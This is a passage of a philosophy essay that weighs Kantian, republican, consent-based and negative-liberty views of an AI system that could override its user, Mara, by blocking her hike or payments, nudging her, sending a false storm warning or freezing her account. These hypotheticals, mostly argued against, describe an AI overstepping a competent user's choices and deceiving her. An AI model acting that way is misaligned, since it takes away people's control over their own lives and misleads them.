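Kant also thought people have an ethical duty of beneficence, which means making other people's happiness one of their own ends. Varden describes this as assisting others in their pursuit of happiness, so the benefactor has to work with the recipient's idea of happiness. Kant says nobody can do good to others, except young children and the insane, by forcing on them a gift that fits only the giver's idea of happiness. An AI system might correctly predict that Mara would be more cheerful in a walking group than alone on a mountain. It could tell her about the group, but enrolling her against her wishes would not be beneficence.

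Kant also asks benefactors to spare recipients humiliation by behaving as if their help were what is due, or only a slight service. An AI rescuer could honestly call its help a slight service, since helping takes it almost no effort. Telling Mara that a discretionary payment is her due would be more troubling, because she might then plan her life around money that the system could withdraw. Allais avoids this difficulty in cases of absolute poverty, where she thinks the recipient does have a claim to support, though not against that particular donor.

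Kant was much harsher about benevolence from governments. In *Theory and Practice*, he imagines a government that treats its subjects as a father treats his young children. They have to rely on the ruler's judgment about how they ought to be happy, and on his kindness in wanting them to be happy at all. Kant calls this "the greatest conceivable despotism". The ruler he describes is not cruel or greedy, so Kant can't be objecting to an abuse of position.

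The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2004) connects this passage to Kant's view that governments exist to protect people's freedom to set and pursue their own ends. According to the Kant Lexicon's *Despotism*, Kant denied that citizens' happiness was a proper end of the state. Public relief is compatible with this because its purpose is to keep people from living at one another's mercy, and they decide what to do with that security.

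Legal entitlement is therefore not enough to satisfy Kant. Parliament could give Mara a right to rent support on condition that an AI system approved her diet, spending and hikes. She would receive the money under a public rule, but would still live under something close to the paternal government that he condemned.

The blocked hike and payment in version 3 are simpler cases, which don't require a theory of poverty. The system takes control of Mara's movements and money for a purpose she rejects. This violates her right to independence, even if the system is correct about her heart.

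The Kantian verdict on version 4 is close to the republican one. If an enforced law forbids the system to freeze Mara's account, its ability to do so doesn't make her dependent. If the law instead let the system act whenever it thought best, she would be managing her money with its permission, even if it did nothing for ten years.

### Dependence without a master

Rafeeq Hasan thinks Ripstein concentrates too much on cases where one person controls or destroys another's powers or means. Institutions can also give some people far more influence than others, even where nobody directly controls anyone's choices. Hasan bases this criticism on Kant's idea of innate equality, that nobody may bind others to more than they can bind him to in return. An employee with savings isn't destitute, but her employer may still be able to set terms she has no real power to negotiate. Hasan's proposed remedies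 include labour law, compulsory bargaining with unions, and a basic income that would make it easier to leave.

Hasan's criticism matters for AI rescuers because a public safety net could end destitution but leave another imbalance in place. Everyone might receive enough to live on while one company's system arranges most people's medical appointments, loans and housing. The company could then change its terms for millions of people at once, and each of them could do little more than accept. Hasan's argument about unequal influence applies to this case, but Weinrib and Ripstein's argument about destitution doesn't obviously do so.

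Mikalsen thinks the disagreement is smaller than it looks. Weinrib and Ripstein already treat poverty as a systemic problem, and both Ripstein and Varden allow the state to regulate working conditions to prevent exploitation. But he agrees with Hasan that justice requires more than relief from poverty, and he uses Jacob Weinrib's work to distinguish two standards. A state must protect people from slave-like dependence to have legitimate authority. Once it has that authority, it must also keep reforming itself towards a republic in which citizens make their own laws.

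The second standard supports reducing inequality as well as poverty, because rich people can turn money into political influence. Mikalsen cites research on the United States which found that people on middle and low incomes have little or no effect on policy when high earners disagree with them. He leaves open how much redistribution this would justify. On this view, a guaranteed rent payment may protect Mara from destitution and still leave her with almost no say over the rules for the AI systems around her.

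### Needs that property law did not create

The argument from property applies well to Mara's rent. Her landlord can evict her because the state will enforce his ownership, so the state has to make sure that she doesn't have to depend on the goodwill of whoever might pay it. Her collapse on the trail is different because property law didn't cause her heart to stop, and an ambulance crew doesn't restore anything that the law had kept from her.

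Allais treats emergencies separately for a similar reason. She thinks people are obliged to help in a sudden disaster, or when a child is drowning, and that such help doesn't wrong the recipient. She also distinguishes begging from asking a stranger to call an ambulance after a car accident. The injured person is asking for help reaching a public service, whereas the beggar needs a private person to take the place of one. Mara's watch does much the same as the stranger when it calls an ambulance, so Allais's objection to charity gives no reason to condemn version 2.

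Property becomes relevant again if Mara can't pay for the ambulance or the hospital. Allais adds in a note that a legitimate state should arguably provide for emergencies, and that leaving them to individual donors is a problem. But the argument from property isn't enough to support this claim. That argument covers people whom the law shuts out from things that others own, and doesn't show that the state must protect everyone against every danger to their health.

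Kant himself distinguished help in temporary distress from alms for continuous need. Mara's case has elements of both, since her collapse lasts minutes but her heart disease lasts for years. If her only protection on the trail is a company's willingness to keep monitoring her pulse for free, she relies on a favour every time she goes out. If she is too poor to buy an alternative, Weinrib and Ripstein's reasoning might support a public monitoring service, although "basic means" would have to cover more than bare survival needs such as food and shelter. If no alternative is available at any price, a Kantian would need another argument for giving her a right to monitoring.

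## The consent view that help wrongs people when it overrides their judgment

Republicans and Kantians judge help largely by the arrangement behind it, such as a master's unchecked power or a tenant's legal claim. Other philosophers judge the act of help itself by how it relates to the recipient's will. On this consent view, calling an ambulance for Mara when she can't speak is very different from blocking her hike after she has said she is going. That difference doesn't depend on who owns the system or what else it has the power to do.

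### Mill's unsafe bridge

Many discussions start from an example in John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). A man is about to walk onto an unsafe bridge, and there is no time to warn him. Mill thought that anyone who saw this could seize the man and turn him back without really infringing his liberty, because liberty means doing what one wants and the man does not want to fall into the river.

Mill's example covers only a bridge that someone has already found to be unsafe. When harm is possible but not certain, Mill thought only the person taking the risk could judge whether their reason was good enough. Others should then, in his view, warn the person and let them cross, unless they are a child, delirious, or too excited or absorbed to think properly.

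An AI system that monitors someone's health will mostly find risks rather than certain harms. If it estimates a 2% chance that Mara's heart will fail on a steep trail, she would probably want to know. But that estimate doesn't determine whether the walk is worth the risk to her.

Mill also objected to many obstacles short of a ban. He accepted warning labels on poisons, since any buyer would want to know of the danger, but he opposed requiring a doctor's certificate for every purchase. He thought a tax meant solely to make alcohol harder to get differed from a ban only in degree, and amounted to one for people who couldn't afford the higher price. By the same reasoning, a system that made Mara fill in a forty-minute questionnaire before each hike would be partly forbidding her to go.

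### Soft and hard paternalism

Joel Feinberg, an American philosopher of law, defended a position close to Mill's, now known as soft paternalism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* explains it by changing the bridge example so that the man speaks only Japanese and nobody present can tell him about the damage. A soft paternalist would hold him back long enough to find out whether he knows about it. If he does, and still wants to cross, she must let him, even if he intends to kill himself. A hard paternalist thinks it is sometimes right to stop him anyway.

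Grill (2010), in *Anti-paternalism and Invalidation of Reasons*, analyses Feinberg's opposition to hard paternalism as the view that a person's own good doesn't count in favour of limiting her liberty. The opposition therefore doesn't depend on how much good an intervention would do. A system couldn't justify cancelling Mara's hike by calculating that this would add three years to her life instead of one.

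The weak point of soft paternalism is its test of voluntariness, which allows restrictions only when the person did not choose "in a substantially voluntary way" (Arneson 1998, *Paternalism*). But nobody chooses with perfect calm and complete information. A system that reads Mara's watch could find on almost any morning that she had slept badly or that her pulse was high, and treat this as proof that she wasn't fit to decide.

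Soft paternalism would then permit nearly everything that hard paternalism does. To prevent this, the threshold has to be low enough that most adults meet it on an ordinary day, and the evidence that Mara falls below it has to be more than the system's assessment that her choice is bad. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which covers England and Wales, an unwise decision is likewise not enough to show that someone is unable to decide.

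The kind of mistake a person is making also matters. The encyclopedia contrasts a man who jumps out of a window because he thinks he will float to the ground with one who jumps because he values spontaneity. Under what it calls weak paternalism, people may restrain only the first man, because he is wrong about the facts. Mara is also wrong about the facts if she thinks a closed trail is open, but she may not be mistaken at all if she thinks a day on the mountain is worth some risk to her heart.

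### Taking over a decision

In his encyclopedia entry on paternalism, Gerald Dworkin suggests three conditions for an act to be paternalistic: it interferes with someone's liberty or autonomy, it is done without her consent, and it is done only because of a belief that it will benefit her. The consent condition covers both people who have objected and people who don't know that anything is happening to them.

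In an influential 2000 article, the philosopher and legal scholar Seana Shiffrin defended a broader view of paternalism as putting one's own judgment in place of another person's because one regards it as better. On this view, a paternalist can take over a decision without restricting anyone's liberty, even by refusing to act. Suppose Mara asks the system to plan a route and it declines because it judges that she ought to practise reading maps. The system has decided for her how she should spend her effort, even though it hasn't stopped her from doing anything.

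The helper's reason matters on this account. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce a grossly one-sided contract, and critics call this paternalistic towards the weaker party. Shiffrin disagrees, because a court can refuse only to avoid assisting in exploitation, without claiming to know the weaker party's interests better than that party does. Likewise, an AI system that refused to help a moneylender collect an extortionate debt from Mara need not be judging her ability to decide what is good for her.

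The political philosopher Jonathan Quong argues that paternalism wrongs people by insulting them. He thinks its core is a negative judgment about someone's capacity to advance her own interests. In his view, treating an adult as if she can't rationally pursue her own good, even temporarily, means treating her as having a lower moral status than other adults. Mill earlier made a related complaint about limiting the number of beer houses to reduce temptation, which he thought suited only a society that treated its workers as children.

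Critics of Quong ask how acting on a well-supported judgment about someone can be wrong merely because the judgment is unflattering. An AI system may be much better than Mara at estimating her risk of a heart attack, but so is her cardiologist, and he doesn't insult her by telling her so. Estimating the risk is a different skill from deciding whether a Saturday in the hills is worth it, and a system can be excellent at estimating without having any claim to decide for her.

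Quong's account is also awkward to apply to software, because it's unclear whether an AI system can hold a low opinion of anyone. Its designers can, and if they set a rule that the system overrides customers whenever a risk passes some threshold, they have judged the competence of people they have never met. Shiffrin's account depends less on insult. On her view, the wrong is taking over someone's decision, which a polite or accurate system can also do.

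### Influence without force

An AI system will often achieve the result it aims for without blocking any options. It could put a walking group at the top of Mara's search results, or add a rest day to her calendar and leave her to delete it. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein call these methods nudges, which are ways of presenting choices that predictably change behavior without forbidding options or significantly changing economic incentives.

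Dworkin doubts that nudges are paternalistic in his sense, since a warning label doesn't interfere with anyone's autonomy. But some nudges work only while people are unaware of them. Dworkin considers the claim that a nudge limits a person's autonomy if, on learning about it, she would reject its influence and it would stop working. A system could apply this test by telling Mara why the walking group is at the top. Disclosure doesn't always stop a nudge from working. In one study of end-of-life care, a default option kept its effect when people knew why someone had chosen it as the default.

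A false storm warning is worse than a hidden nudge because it makes Mara reason from a lie, so that even careful, sound reasoning leads her to do what the system decided.

### How the law treats uninvited helpers

Courts have long dealt with people who help without being asked and then seek payment. *Restitution and the Rescue of Life* (McInnes, 1994) discusses the traditional English attitude, which goes back to nineteenth-century judgments. In one, the judge asked, "One cleans another's shoes; what can the other do but put them on?" The owner of the shoes is better off, but he never got to decide whether clean shoes were worth the money.

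Lawyers call this sort of helper an officious intermeddler. A decision of the Florida District Courts of Appeal (2024) repeats the general American rule that people don't have to pay for a benefit they never requested, unless special circumstances justified the intervention. The helper's position is worse when the people being helped openly object. LexPlug's *Knaus v. Dennler* summarises a dispute in which neighbours repaired shared property although the other owners objected. They couldn't recover the cost, and the court upheld a trespass judgment against them because their contractor had entered a neighbour's land despite an instruction to stay off.

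Many courts make an exception for emergencies. According to Past Paper Hero's *Nursing Care Services, Inc. v. Dobos*, a provider can recover the value of services needed to prevent serious bodily harm if the recipient couldn't effectively consent at the time. McCamus argues in *Necessitous Intervention* that courts have accepted a general principle behind such cases, with limits that exclude meddlers and helpers who do no good.

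McInnes explains that rescue differs from forcing a benefit on someone against her wishes, because it gives her one she hasn't requested but would welcome. In an emergency, the circumstances force the help on her more than the rescuer does. He would generally repay rescuers' expenses but not reward them, partly because large rewards might tempt scoundrels to create emergencies. A company that earned a fee each time its AI system stepped in would have a milder version of the same temptation, since it could profit by counting more things as emergencies.

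Civil-law countries, whose legal systems descend from Roman law, have a doctrine called *negotiorum gestio*, or the management of another person's affairs. It lets someone who mends an absent neighbour's burst pipe claim back what he spent. The German Civil Code requires the helper to act in the neighbour's interests and follow her actual or presumed wishes. He must tell her as soon as he can and then wait for her decision, unless waiting would be dangerous. If he should have realised that she didn't want his help, he is liable for damage he causes even if he worked carefully.

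These rules mostly determine who pays, and a court that refuses the shoe-cleaner his fee doesn't hold that he wronged anyone. Medical law deals more directly with whether the help was permissible. Doctors may treat an unconscious patient in an emergency, but a competent patient may refuse treatment even if she will die without it. In *Malette v. Shulman* (1990), a Canadian case, a doctor gave blood to an unconscious Jehovah's Witness although staff had found a card in her purse refusing transfusions. The courts awarded her $20,000 for battery, even though he may well have saved her life.

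Despite their different purposes, these areas of law treat unrequested help as acceptable under much the same conditions:

1. The need is serious, and waiting would make matters worse.
2. The helper has no chance to ask in time.
3. The helper knows of no refusal.
4. The helper returns control to the recipient as soon as she can take it.

### A helper that could have asked

The second condition usually does most to excuse a rescuer, and it changes most when the helper is always present. A passer-by at the river has never met the man on the bridge, but Mara's system has been with her for years, can talk to her over breakfast, and could easily translate from Japanese. If it learned at eight in the morning that a footbridge on her route had collapsed, it couldn't justify a drastic intervention at noon by saying that there was no time to warn her.

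If a surgeon wants to remove something extra during an operation, and could have asked the patient at any of three earlier meetings, her being under anaesthetic is a poor excuse for doing it without asking her. An AI system that waits until Mara can't answer has likewise helped to create the situation in which it acts without her answer.

An always-present helper may still sometimes act unasked. Some emergencies are unforeseen, and some happen on the first day. Mara may also refuse to discuss the subject. Occasionally asking would be dangerous, for example if the system suspects that a violent partner reads someone's messages. But these excuses are narrower than a passing stranger's, and they shrink further as the system gets to know the recipient.

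Asking for consent has drawbacks too. Someone who has to answer thirty questions a day about hypothetical disasters may stop reading them, so any rule that requires asking first has to be selective. Asking repeatedly can also pressure people into agreeing. If Mara refuses location tracking in January and the system asks again every morning until she gives in, her eventual yes mostly shows that she was tired of being asked.

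What the system can assume from her silence depends on the case. If she never answers a question about ambulances, it can reasonably assume that she would want one, as most people would. It can't assume that she would want her sister told how much she drinks.

### Whether a forecast can replace an answer

A system that knows Mara well might predict her answer instead of asking her. Philosophers already debate a medical version of this. In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) proposed an AI model that would use a person's own writings and records to infer which treatment she would want if she lost the ability to decide. Earlier proposals relied on surveys and demographic patterns, which critics thought gave too little information about the individual.

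Patients who can't decide for themselves need better ways of having their wishes identified. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) reports that roughly a quarter to a third of hospitalised adults can't make key decisions when they arise, and that relatives who decide for them misjudge their wishes in about a third of hypothetical cases. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) reports that a prototype has reached an average accuracy of up to 70.6%, which is at least as good as typical estimates for relatives. In a separate study of 1,052 people, AI models used two-hour interviews to predict participants' survey answers about 85% as accurately as the participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later.

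Greater accuracy would not answer every objection. Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, asks why anyone should care what a person would have agreed to. Hypothetical water does not help a thirsty man, and hypothetical consent seems equally useless. Another objection is that hypothetical consent is superfluous. If an unconscious patient would accept a blood transfusion because she wants to live, her wish to live seems to justify the transfusion directly.

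Enoch thinks hypothetical consent still matters in some cases. He compares two patients who would refuse a transfusion if awake. One is afraid of needles and wishes he weren't. The other is a Christian Scientist whose refusal expresses her deepest commitments. Once the first patient is unconscious, the main objection to treating him disappears, but the objection to treating the second remains because treatment would still go against who she has chosen to be.

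Enoch uses such cases to distinguish two things that people may want from autonomy: living in line with their deep commitments, which he calls non-alienation, and having the final say over certain matters, which he calls sovereignty. If his daughter refuses to pass him the salt because she worries about his health, she threatens none of his deep commitments, but whether to salt his dinner is still his decision. A forecast of someone's wishes can serve non-alienation but not sovereignty, which requires respecting the decision the person actually makes.

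If Mara is unconscious and doctors must choose between two treatments, a good forecast of her preferences may help them avoid one she would have hated. If she is awake, the system can ask her, and predicting that she would say yes does not give it permission. Enoch mentions Japa Pallikkathayil's example of a colleague who would gladly lend you a book if you asked, but would resent your taking it without asking. He has a complaint even if you correctly predicted that he would consent.

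Predicted consent also leaves nobody to check the helper. Mara can dispute a claim that she agreed to something, but a claim that she would have agreed is harder for her to dispute, especially if the system making the claim has ten years of her messages.

In their 2026 article, Earp and colleagues write that the goal of the medical predictors is to find treatments that fit a patient's deeper values, so a fear of needles shouldn't rule out an injection. The predictors therefore don't aim to forecast what she would say. That makes sense for someone who can't speak. Applied to Mara while she is awake, the same model might predict both that she will insist on going hiking and that her deeper values favour staying at home. The system would then have a reason to overrule her in the name of consent.

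Marco Annoni argues in *It is not about autonomy* (2024) that delivering the "right" treatment is not the same as respecting autonomy. If matching a patient's values were enough, he suggests, doctors could secretly give a placebo to a competent patient who would probably have approved. *Respecting formerly autonomous persons* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2025) replies that a competent patient's current choices have clear priority, and that predicting preferences is only for people who can no longer choose.

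This reply works if someone other than the predictor decides whether the patient can still choose. In a hospital, doctors usually decide this. An AI rescuer might make both judgments, and could then declare Mara unable to choose and act on its prediction instead of her actual answer.

Prediction is safer when it is used to prepare questions. Funer and Hempeler give more weight to instructions that people write in advance, and they cite Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock's point that such an instruction is an act of will as well as evidence of a preference. Earp and colleagues answer that campaigns to get people to write these documents have had limited success for decades. But they welcome a suggestion that could satisfy both sides, in which a predictor drafts the document and the person corrects and approves it while she still can. Mara's system could draft her emergency instructions this way,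 and they would become her own decisions once she approved them.

### The case for overriding a competent choice

Some philosophers deny that competent adults must always be allowed to decide for themselves. In *Against Autonomy* (2012), Sarah Conly draws on psychological research to argue that people often choose badly by their own standards because they discount the future and overrate their luck. Someone who wants a long life may still smoke, for example. Conly thinks the law may stop people from making such choices if doing so serves their own long-term ends, works, does more good than harm, and is more efficient than the alternatives. Jason Hanna goes further in *In Our Best Interest* (2018), arguing that people may intervene in someone's affairs whenever this is best for her and wrongs nobody else.

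An AI rescuer seems to strengthen the case for paternalism. A ban on cigarettes also restricts smokers who have thought about the risks and accept them, whereas a system that knew someone well could step in only when that person was making a grave mistake. Suppose Mara is about to put her whole pension into a friend's hopeless restaurant. She is sober, has read the accounts, and still wants to go ahead after the system has shown her that nine similar restaurants failed. She would be angry for an afternoon if the system blocked the payment, but she may lose her flat if it doesn't. It is hard to insist that her right to make this decision is worth that risk to her.

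Part of the reply to Conly is that her argument is limited in scope. She defends laws, which legislatures debate and courts can review, so her argument doesn't automatically extend to a company's software. Pope notes that Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, two leading bioethicists, defend individual acts of hard paternalism but not hard paternalist policies. An AI system's rule for overriding people is a policy when it applies to millions of users, even if each intervention looks like a single act. Conly's argument is also about choices that defeat people's own goals. It may apply to the restaurant if Mara's goal is a secure old age, but it doesn't show that she is wrong to love mountains.

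A second reply is that running one's own life is part of a good life. Mill thought a person's voluntary choice was evidence that what he chose was desirable to him, or at least bearable. Hanna can accept this and still say that other goods sometimes outweigh running one's own life, which seems a fair answer in the restaurant case. A defender of consent then has to rely on Feinberg's and Enoch's claim that some decisions belong to a person whatever the balance of benefits. That claim will probably not persuade anyone who finds the restaurant case compelling.

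The consent view is easier to defend as a claim about what wrongs people than as an absolute ban. Enoch says there are reasons both to save the Christian Scientist's life and to respect her refusal, and he doesn't find it obvious which are weightier. On the first reading, overriding Mara would wrong her even if preventing a catastrophe justified it. A system that did so would owe her an explanation and a way to reverse the override, and couldn't treat what it did as ordinary good service.

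### Applying the view to Mara

Calling the ambulance in version 2 meets the conditions the law suggests. Mara's need is urgent, she can't speak, and she has never refused. If the system had known her for years, it should already have asked what she wanted in an emergency, but failing to ask is no reason to leave her on the ground now. The verdict would change if she had told it never to call an ambulance. Once she wakes up, the decisions are hers again, so the system shouldn't agree to surgery on her behalf, and its success gives it no authority over her next hike.

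Blocking the hike in version 3 wrongs her because she is competent, she knows about her heart, and the system has had ample chance to warn her. The system may tell her the risk plainly and ask whether she would carry a beacon, but it has to let her go if she still wants to.

Whether the system may block the payment depends on what Mara believes. If she thinks she is paying her landlord but the account belongs to a fraudster, she is like the man on the bridge, because she doesn't want to do what she is about to do. The system may hold the payment while it warns her. If the fraudster has kept her on the phone for two hours, she may also be in the agitated state that Mill treated as an exception, which could justify a hold until she has had time to think. But if she then understands the evidence and repeats the instruction, continuing to block the payment would be hard paternalism.

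Version 4 is a much smaller problem for the consent view than for republicanism. For ten years the system has neither acted on Mara without her agreement nor replaced her judgment with its own, so she has no act of help to complain about. On this view, the system's unused power puts her in danger of being wronged but does not yet wrong her.

Two complaints are still possible. On Shiffrin's account, a system can be paternalistic by leaving things out, and over ten apparently quiet years it might have kept a hundred news stories from Mara because they would upset her. And if its terms of service allow it to override any customer it considers mistaken, Quong could object to the low opinion of Mara that those terms express, even if the system has never used them. Enoch's idea of sovereignty is even closer to the republican position. Like Sparrow, he thinks that a government whose subjects have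 no say is a dictatorship, however well it suits them.

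## The case for accepting a benevolent AI rescuer

Some philosophers would say that Mara has lost almost none of her freedom in version 4, because the system has never interfered with her. Others accept that living under its power takes away some of her freedom, but think she gets something more valuable in return. Someone who rejects one of these arguments can still accept the other.

### Freedom as not being prevented

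Pure negative liberty is the view that only actual or probable prevention of a person's actions reduces her freedom. Its best-known defenders are Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer. In *Freedom and the Rule of Law*, Kramer (2010) says that a person is free to do something if and only if she is able to do it. She is unfree to do it if other people's actions, or their dispositions to act, prevent her from doing what she could otherwise do, whether or not she ever tries.

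People can also lack a freedom without anyone being to blame. Kramer can't run a mile in under three minutes, so he isn't free to do it, but he isn't unfree to do it either, because nobody is stopping him. If Mara's heart fails on a slope, she loses the freedom to reach the top, but nobody has made her unfree, whereas the system would make her unfree to go out if it locked her front door.

This view is stricter than republicanism in one respect. Moen (2023), in *Republican Freedom and Liberal Neutrality*, explains that every act of prevention counts as a restriction on freedom, even one that the person asked for. If Bob keeps the key to Andrea's alcohol cupboard because she told him to, she is unfree to open it. Likewise, Mara is unfree to make a payment on the day the system holds it, even though she wrote the rule.

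A good result doesn't cancel a loss of freedom. Kramer imagines Kevin, a gifted pianist who will fulfil his talent only if someone chains him to his piano for several hours a day. Theories of positive liberty identify freedom with achieving something worthwhile, so a theory based on artistic achievement would imply that the chains take away none of Kevin's freedom. Kramer calls this kind of position "indefensibly sinister". Defenders of pure negative liberty therefore have to admit that blocking Mara's hike in version 3 takes away some of her freedom, even if it saves her life.

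The view is more permissive in another respect. Pettit notes that Carter and Kramer count only the removal of an option as interference. If the system gives Mara a false storm warning, the trail stays open, so on this view she is still free to hike it, even though she stays at home because of a lie. Defenders can say that the lie wrongs her in some other way, but a theory of freedom that omits deception leaves out a lot if people use it to judge a helper that works mainly by talking to them.

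Threats do reduce overall freedom, because Carter and Kramer measure it by the combinations of options a person can exercise, either together or one after another. Suppose the system would freeze Mara's account for a week if she went hiking. She can hike, or she can buy her sister a train ticket that week, but she can't do both. She has lost that combination even if she never hikes. Carter and Shnayderman (2018), in *The Impossibility of “Freedom as Independence”*, borrow an image from Joel Feinberg, who compared a person's liberties to railway lines. Some choices lead onto main lines with many further junctions and others lead into sidings, so someone who controls the points can reduce a traveller's freedom without touching the track she is on.

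Counting combinations also helps answer Pettit's objection that this view lets people free themselves by flattering whoever has power over them. Moen describes Kramer's example of Barry, a bully who won't let Ernest eat an apple until Ernest has curried favour with him. Currying favour gives Ernest no new freedom, because he was already free to eat the apple after humbling himself, and that was the only way he was ever free to eat it. Similarly, if the system lets Mara hike only after she has answered its questions satisfactorily, doing so doesn't make her any freer.

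Carter infers that the two theories will usually agree about how free people are and which laws would make them freer. A typical master is likely to punish disobedience, and that likelihood already reduces his slaves' negative liberty. The theories disagree when someone has great power but would never use it.

### The gentle giant

Kramer invented such a case, which *The Republican Dilemma* (Moen, 2020) examines at length. A giant lives near a village and could easily become its tyrant, but he loathes company and prefers to stay in his cave. The probability that he will interfere with anyone is "effectively zero", and the villagers, who know this, live without fear. Kramer accepts that the giant dominates them by Pettit's criteria but denies that this significantly reduces anyone's overall liberty. Quentin Skinner, a historian who revived the republican idea of freedom alongside Pettit, disagrees.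 He thinks that if the giant could interfere at will and with impunity, "the community is wholly enslaved".

Moen compares this village with one that has set up institutions to restrain the giant. The institutions don't let the villagers do anything they couldn't do before. The villagers can do slightly less, because they have to build and maintain the institutions, and the giant has lost some options too. On the pure negative view, the restraint has reduced freedom overall. Moen adds that the villagers could reasonably object to the restraint, and that they seem to pass Pettit's eyeball test without it, since they have no good reason to fear the giant. If so, Pettit's test would count the village without these institutions as free.

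People can also be less free than their legal protections suggest. Moen discusses an example from Keith Dowding in which two societies have identical laws and courts, but women in one constantly have to sue to have their liberties respected. Defenders of negative liberty can say these women are less free, but someone who judged freedom only by legal status could not. The same would be true of two customers with identical rights of appeal if the system blocked one every week and never blocked the other. Pettit can accept this, because he thinks a free society needs good social norms as well as good laws.

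However, the giant is a poor model for an AI rescuer. He is harmless because he wants nothing to do with the villagers. An AI rescuer is there all day, reads people's messages, and has the job of keeping them from harm. Its goodwill doesn't make interference unlikely, as the giant's indifference does, because a wish to protect Mara might itself lead it to stop her from hiking.

Carter and Shnayderman are similarly cautious about the kindly slave-owner. They say that a slave could be "virtually as free" as anyone else only if the owner were extremely unlikely to interfere whatever the slave tried to do, to sell or give the slave away, or to die without having arranged for the slave's release. They call these conditions mind-bogglingly unrealistic. For Mara's system, the corresponding conditions would cover everything she might try to do, a sale of the company, and what would happen to the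 system if the company failed, and a friendly manner doesn't satisfy any of them.

### A thousand choices a year

Robert Goodin, whose account of institutional aid emphasised relief for helpers, also wrote about freedom and probability with the philosopher Frank Jackson. *Freedom and Actual Interference* (Goldwater 2020) quotes the opening of their paper "Freedom from Fear", in which they want to paint their house white but a city ordinance prohibits it. They think it would be odd to say that the city limits their freedom only when a constable arrives with handcuffs, but premature to take fright whenever one might conceivably appear. They therefore define freedom as "the absence of any probable external impediments to action".

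Carter and Shnayderman add that the relevant probability is the chance of interference if the person attempts the action. If a system has never stopped Mara only because she has never attempted anything it would object to, its record is weak evidence of how free she is to attempt such things.

The system's constant presence matters because even a small chance of interference accumulates over many choices. Suppose that Mara makes 1,000 choices a year that the system could block, and that it has the same small, independent chance, *p*, of blocking each one. The chance that it blocks none of them in a year is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰.

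| Chance of interference in each choice | Average number of interferences a year | Chance of an undisturbed year | Chance of ten undisturbed years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 0.1 | 90% | 37% |
| One in a million | 0.001 | 99.9% | 99% |

A stranger who met Mara once might have a 0.1% chance of meddling. A system with the same chance of meddling in each of the 1,000 choices she makes in a year would probably interfere at least once. For the system to be as likely to leave her alone all year as the stranger is in one meeting, its chance of meddling in each choice would have to be about a thousand times smaller.

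The chance of an undisturbed year doesn't measure freedom by itself, since the one blocked choice might be about a brand of tea. In practice, a system meant to protect Mara would probably leave her shopping alone and concentrate on her hikes. Suppose it never interferes with 990 of her choices but has a 10% chance of blocking each of ten hikes. The average is still 0.1% per choice and her chance of an undisturbed year is still about 35%, but every interference now affects something she loves.

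The rate would also differ between people. Carter and Shnayderman compare how the Patriot Act, an American law that gave the government wide new powers, affects two people. Joe is a white Christian who works for an insurance company in rural South Dakota, and Musa is a devout Muslim from Pakistan who is studying nuclear physics. Officials are much more likely to use the powers against Musa, so on the probability view the law reduces his freedom much more than Joe's. Similarly, because Mara has heart disease and debts, a protective system has many more reasons to step in with her than with a healthy neighbour who has savings.

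Her ten years without interference are weaker evidence than they seem, because they cover only about 10,000 choices. If the true chance of interference were 0.03% per choice, a ten-year run like hers would still happen about one time in twenty, and the chance of an eleventh year without interference would be only 74%. To justify a figure like one in a million, the company would need much more evidence, such as records from many similar customers or a detailed understanding of how the system makes decisions.

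### How one update could change the odds

Republicans object that the rate depends on the company, which could change it with a single software update. A system that had interfered with one choice in a million could start interfering with one in ten the next day.

Defenders of the probability view can include this in the calculation. Suppose the rate is one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that an update at the start of the year will make the system so intrusive that it is bound to interfere. Mara's chance of an undisturbed year then falls from 99.9% to about 98.9%. Most of the risk comes from the update, and the system's past behaviour is weak evidence about it. The assumption of independence also fails, because the same update would affect all of Mara's later choices and could reach millions of other customers on the same day.

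Pettit replied to Goodin and Jackson in "Freedom and Probability" (2008). *Freedom as non-domination, robustness, and distant threats* describes his position as "bounded probabilism". On this view, a low probability of interference is enough for freedom only when the power to interfere has yet to be acquired. If the system already has access to Mara's bank account, and an update would only need to change the conditions under which it blocks payments, whoever controls the updates already has power over her money. A low probability of interference reflects what those people are likely to want, and she still depends on their wanting it.

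Defenders of negative liberty usually answer, as Carter and Shnayderman report, that if interference is that improbable, Mara's position isn't precarious and she has nothing to fear, so there is no reason to call her unfree. The two sides now disagree about what freedom is, so more data about the system wouldn't settle the matter.

Carter and Shnayderman also argue that if the mere possibility of interference makes people unfree, no one can be free. They mainly criticize a theory by Christian List and Laura Valentini, on which a person is made unfree by any constraint that is absent only by luck. A man's wife could stab him with a kitchen knife while he naps, and a waiter could poison his lunch, so on this theory he would never be free to do anything. Pettit can avoid this conclusion in ordinary cases because the wife and the waiter couldn't act with impunity. But Carter and Shnayderman think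 the possibility that some group will take over the state is still a problem for his view.

Gerald Gaus raised a related objection. He imagined a former Soviet general in Ukraine who kept a battery of nuclear missiles through the 1990s "for old times' sake" and maintained them as a hobby. Gaus, who had never heard of the general, was a little less safe than he thought. But he found it absurd to say that he became freer when the general gave the missiles up.

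Some republicans would reply that the general couldn't dominate people with whom he had no social relationship. That reply wouldn't apply to an AI rescuer, which deals with Mara every day. *Freedom as non-domination, robustness, and distant threats* instead accepts Gaus's conclusion and denies that it is absurd. A private person with unregulated missiles does threaten everyone's freedom, however unlikely he is to launch them, and the example shows a serious gap in the institutions that should protect people. It is sensible to think about an AI system's unused powers in the same way. An unchecked ability to freeze accounts may hardly affect Mara's daily life, but it shows that a safeguard is missing, which someone could add before anything went wrong.

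### Power that a person welcomes

Suppose Mara knows that the system can override her and thinks this is good for her. Harbour (2012), in *Non-domination and pure negative liberty*, argues that such cases create a dilemma for Pettit. He could say that domination doesn't limit a person's freedom if she regards it as consistent with her own best interests. Then Mara is free as long as she trusts the system, but a slave who thought his master knew best would be free too. Or he could say that domination limits her freedom whatever she thinks. Then a regulator who disconnected the system over her protests would be forcing her to be free, which Pettit explicitly wants to avoid.

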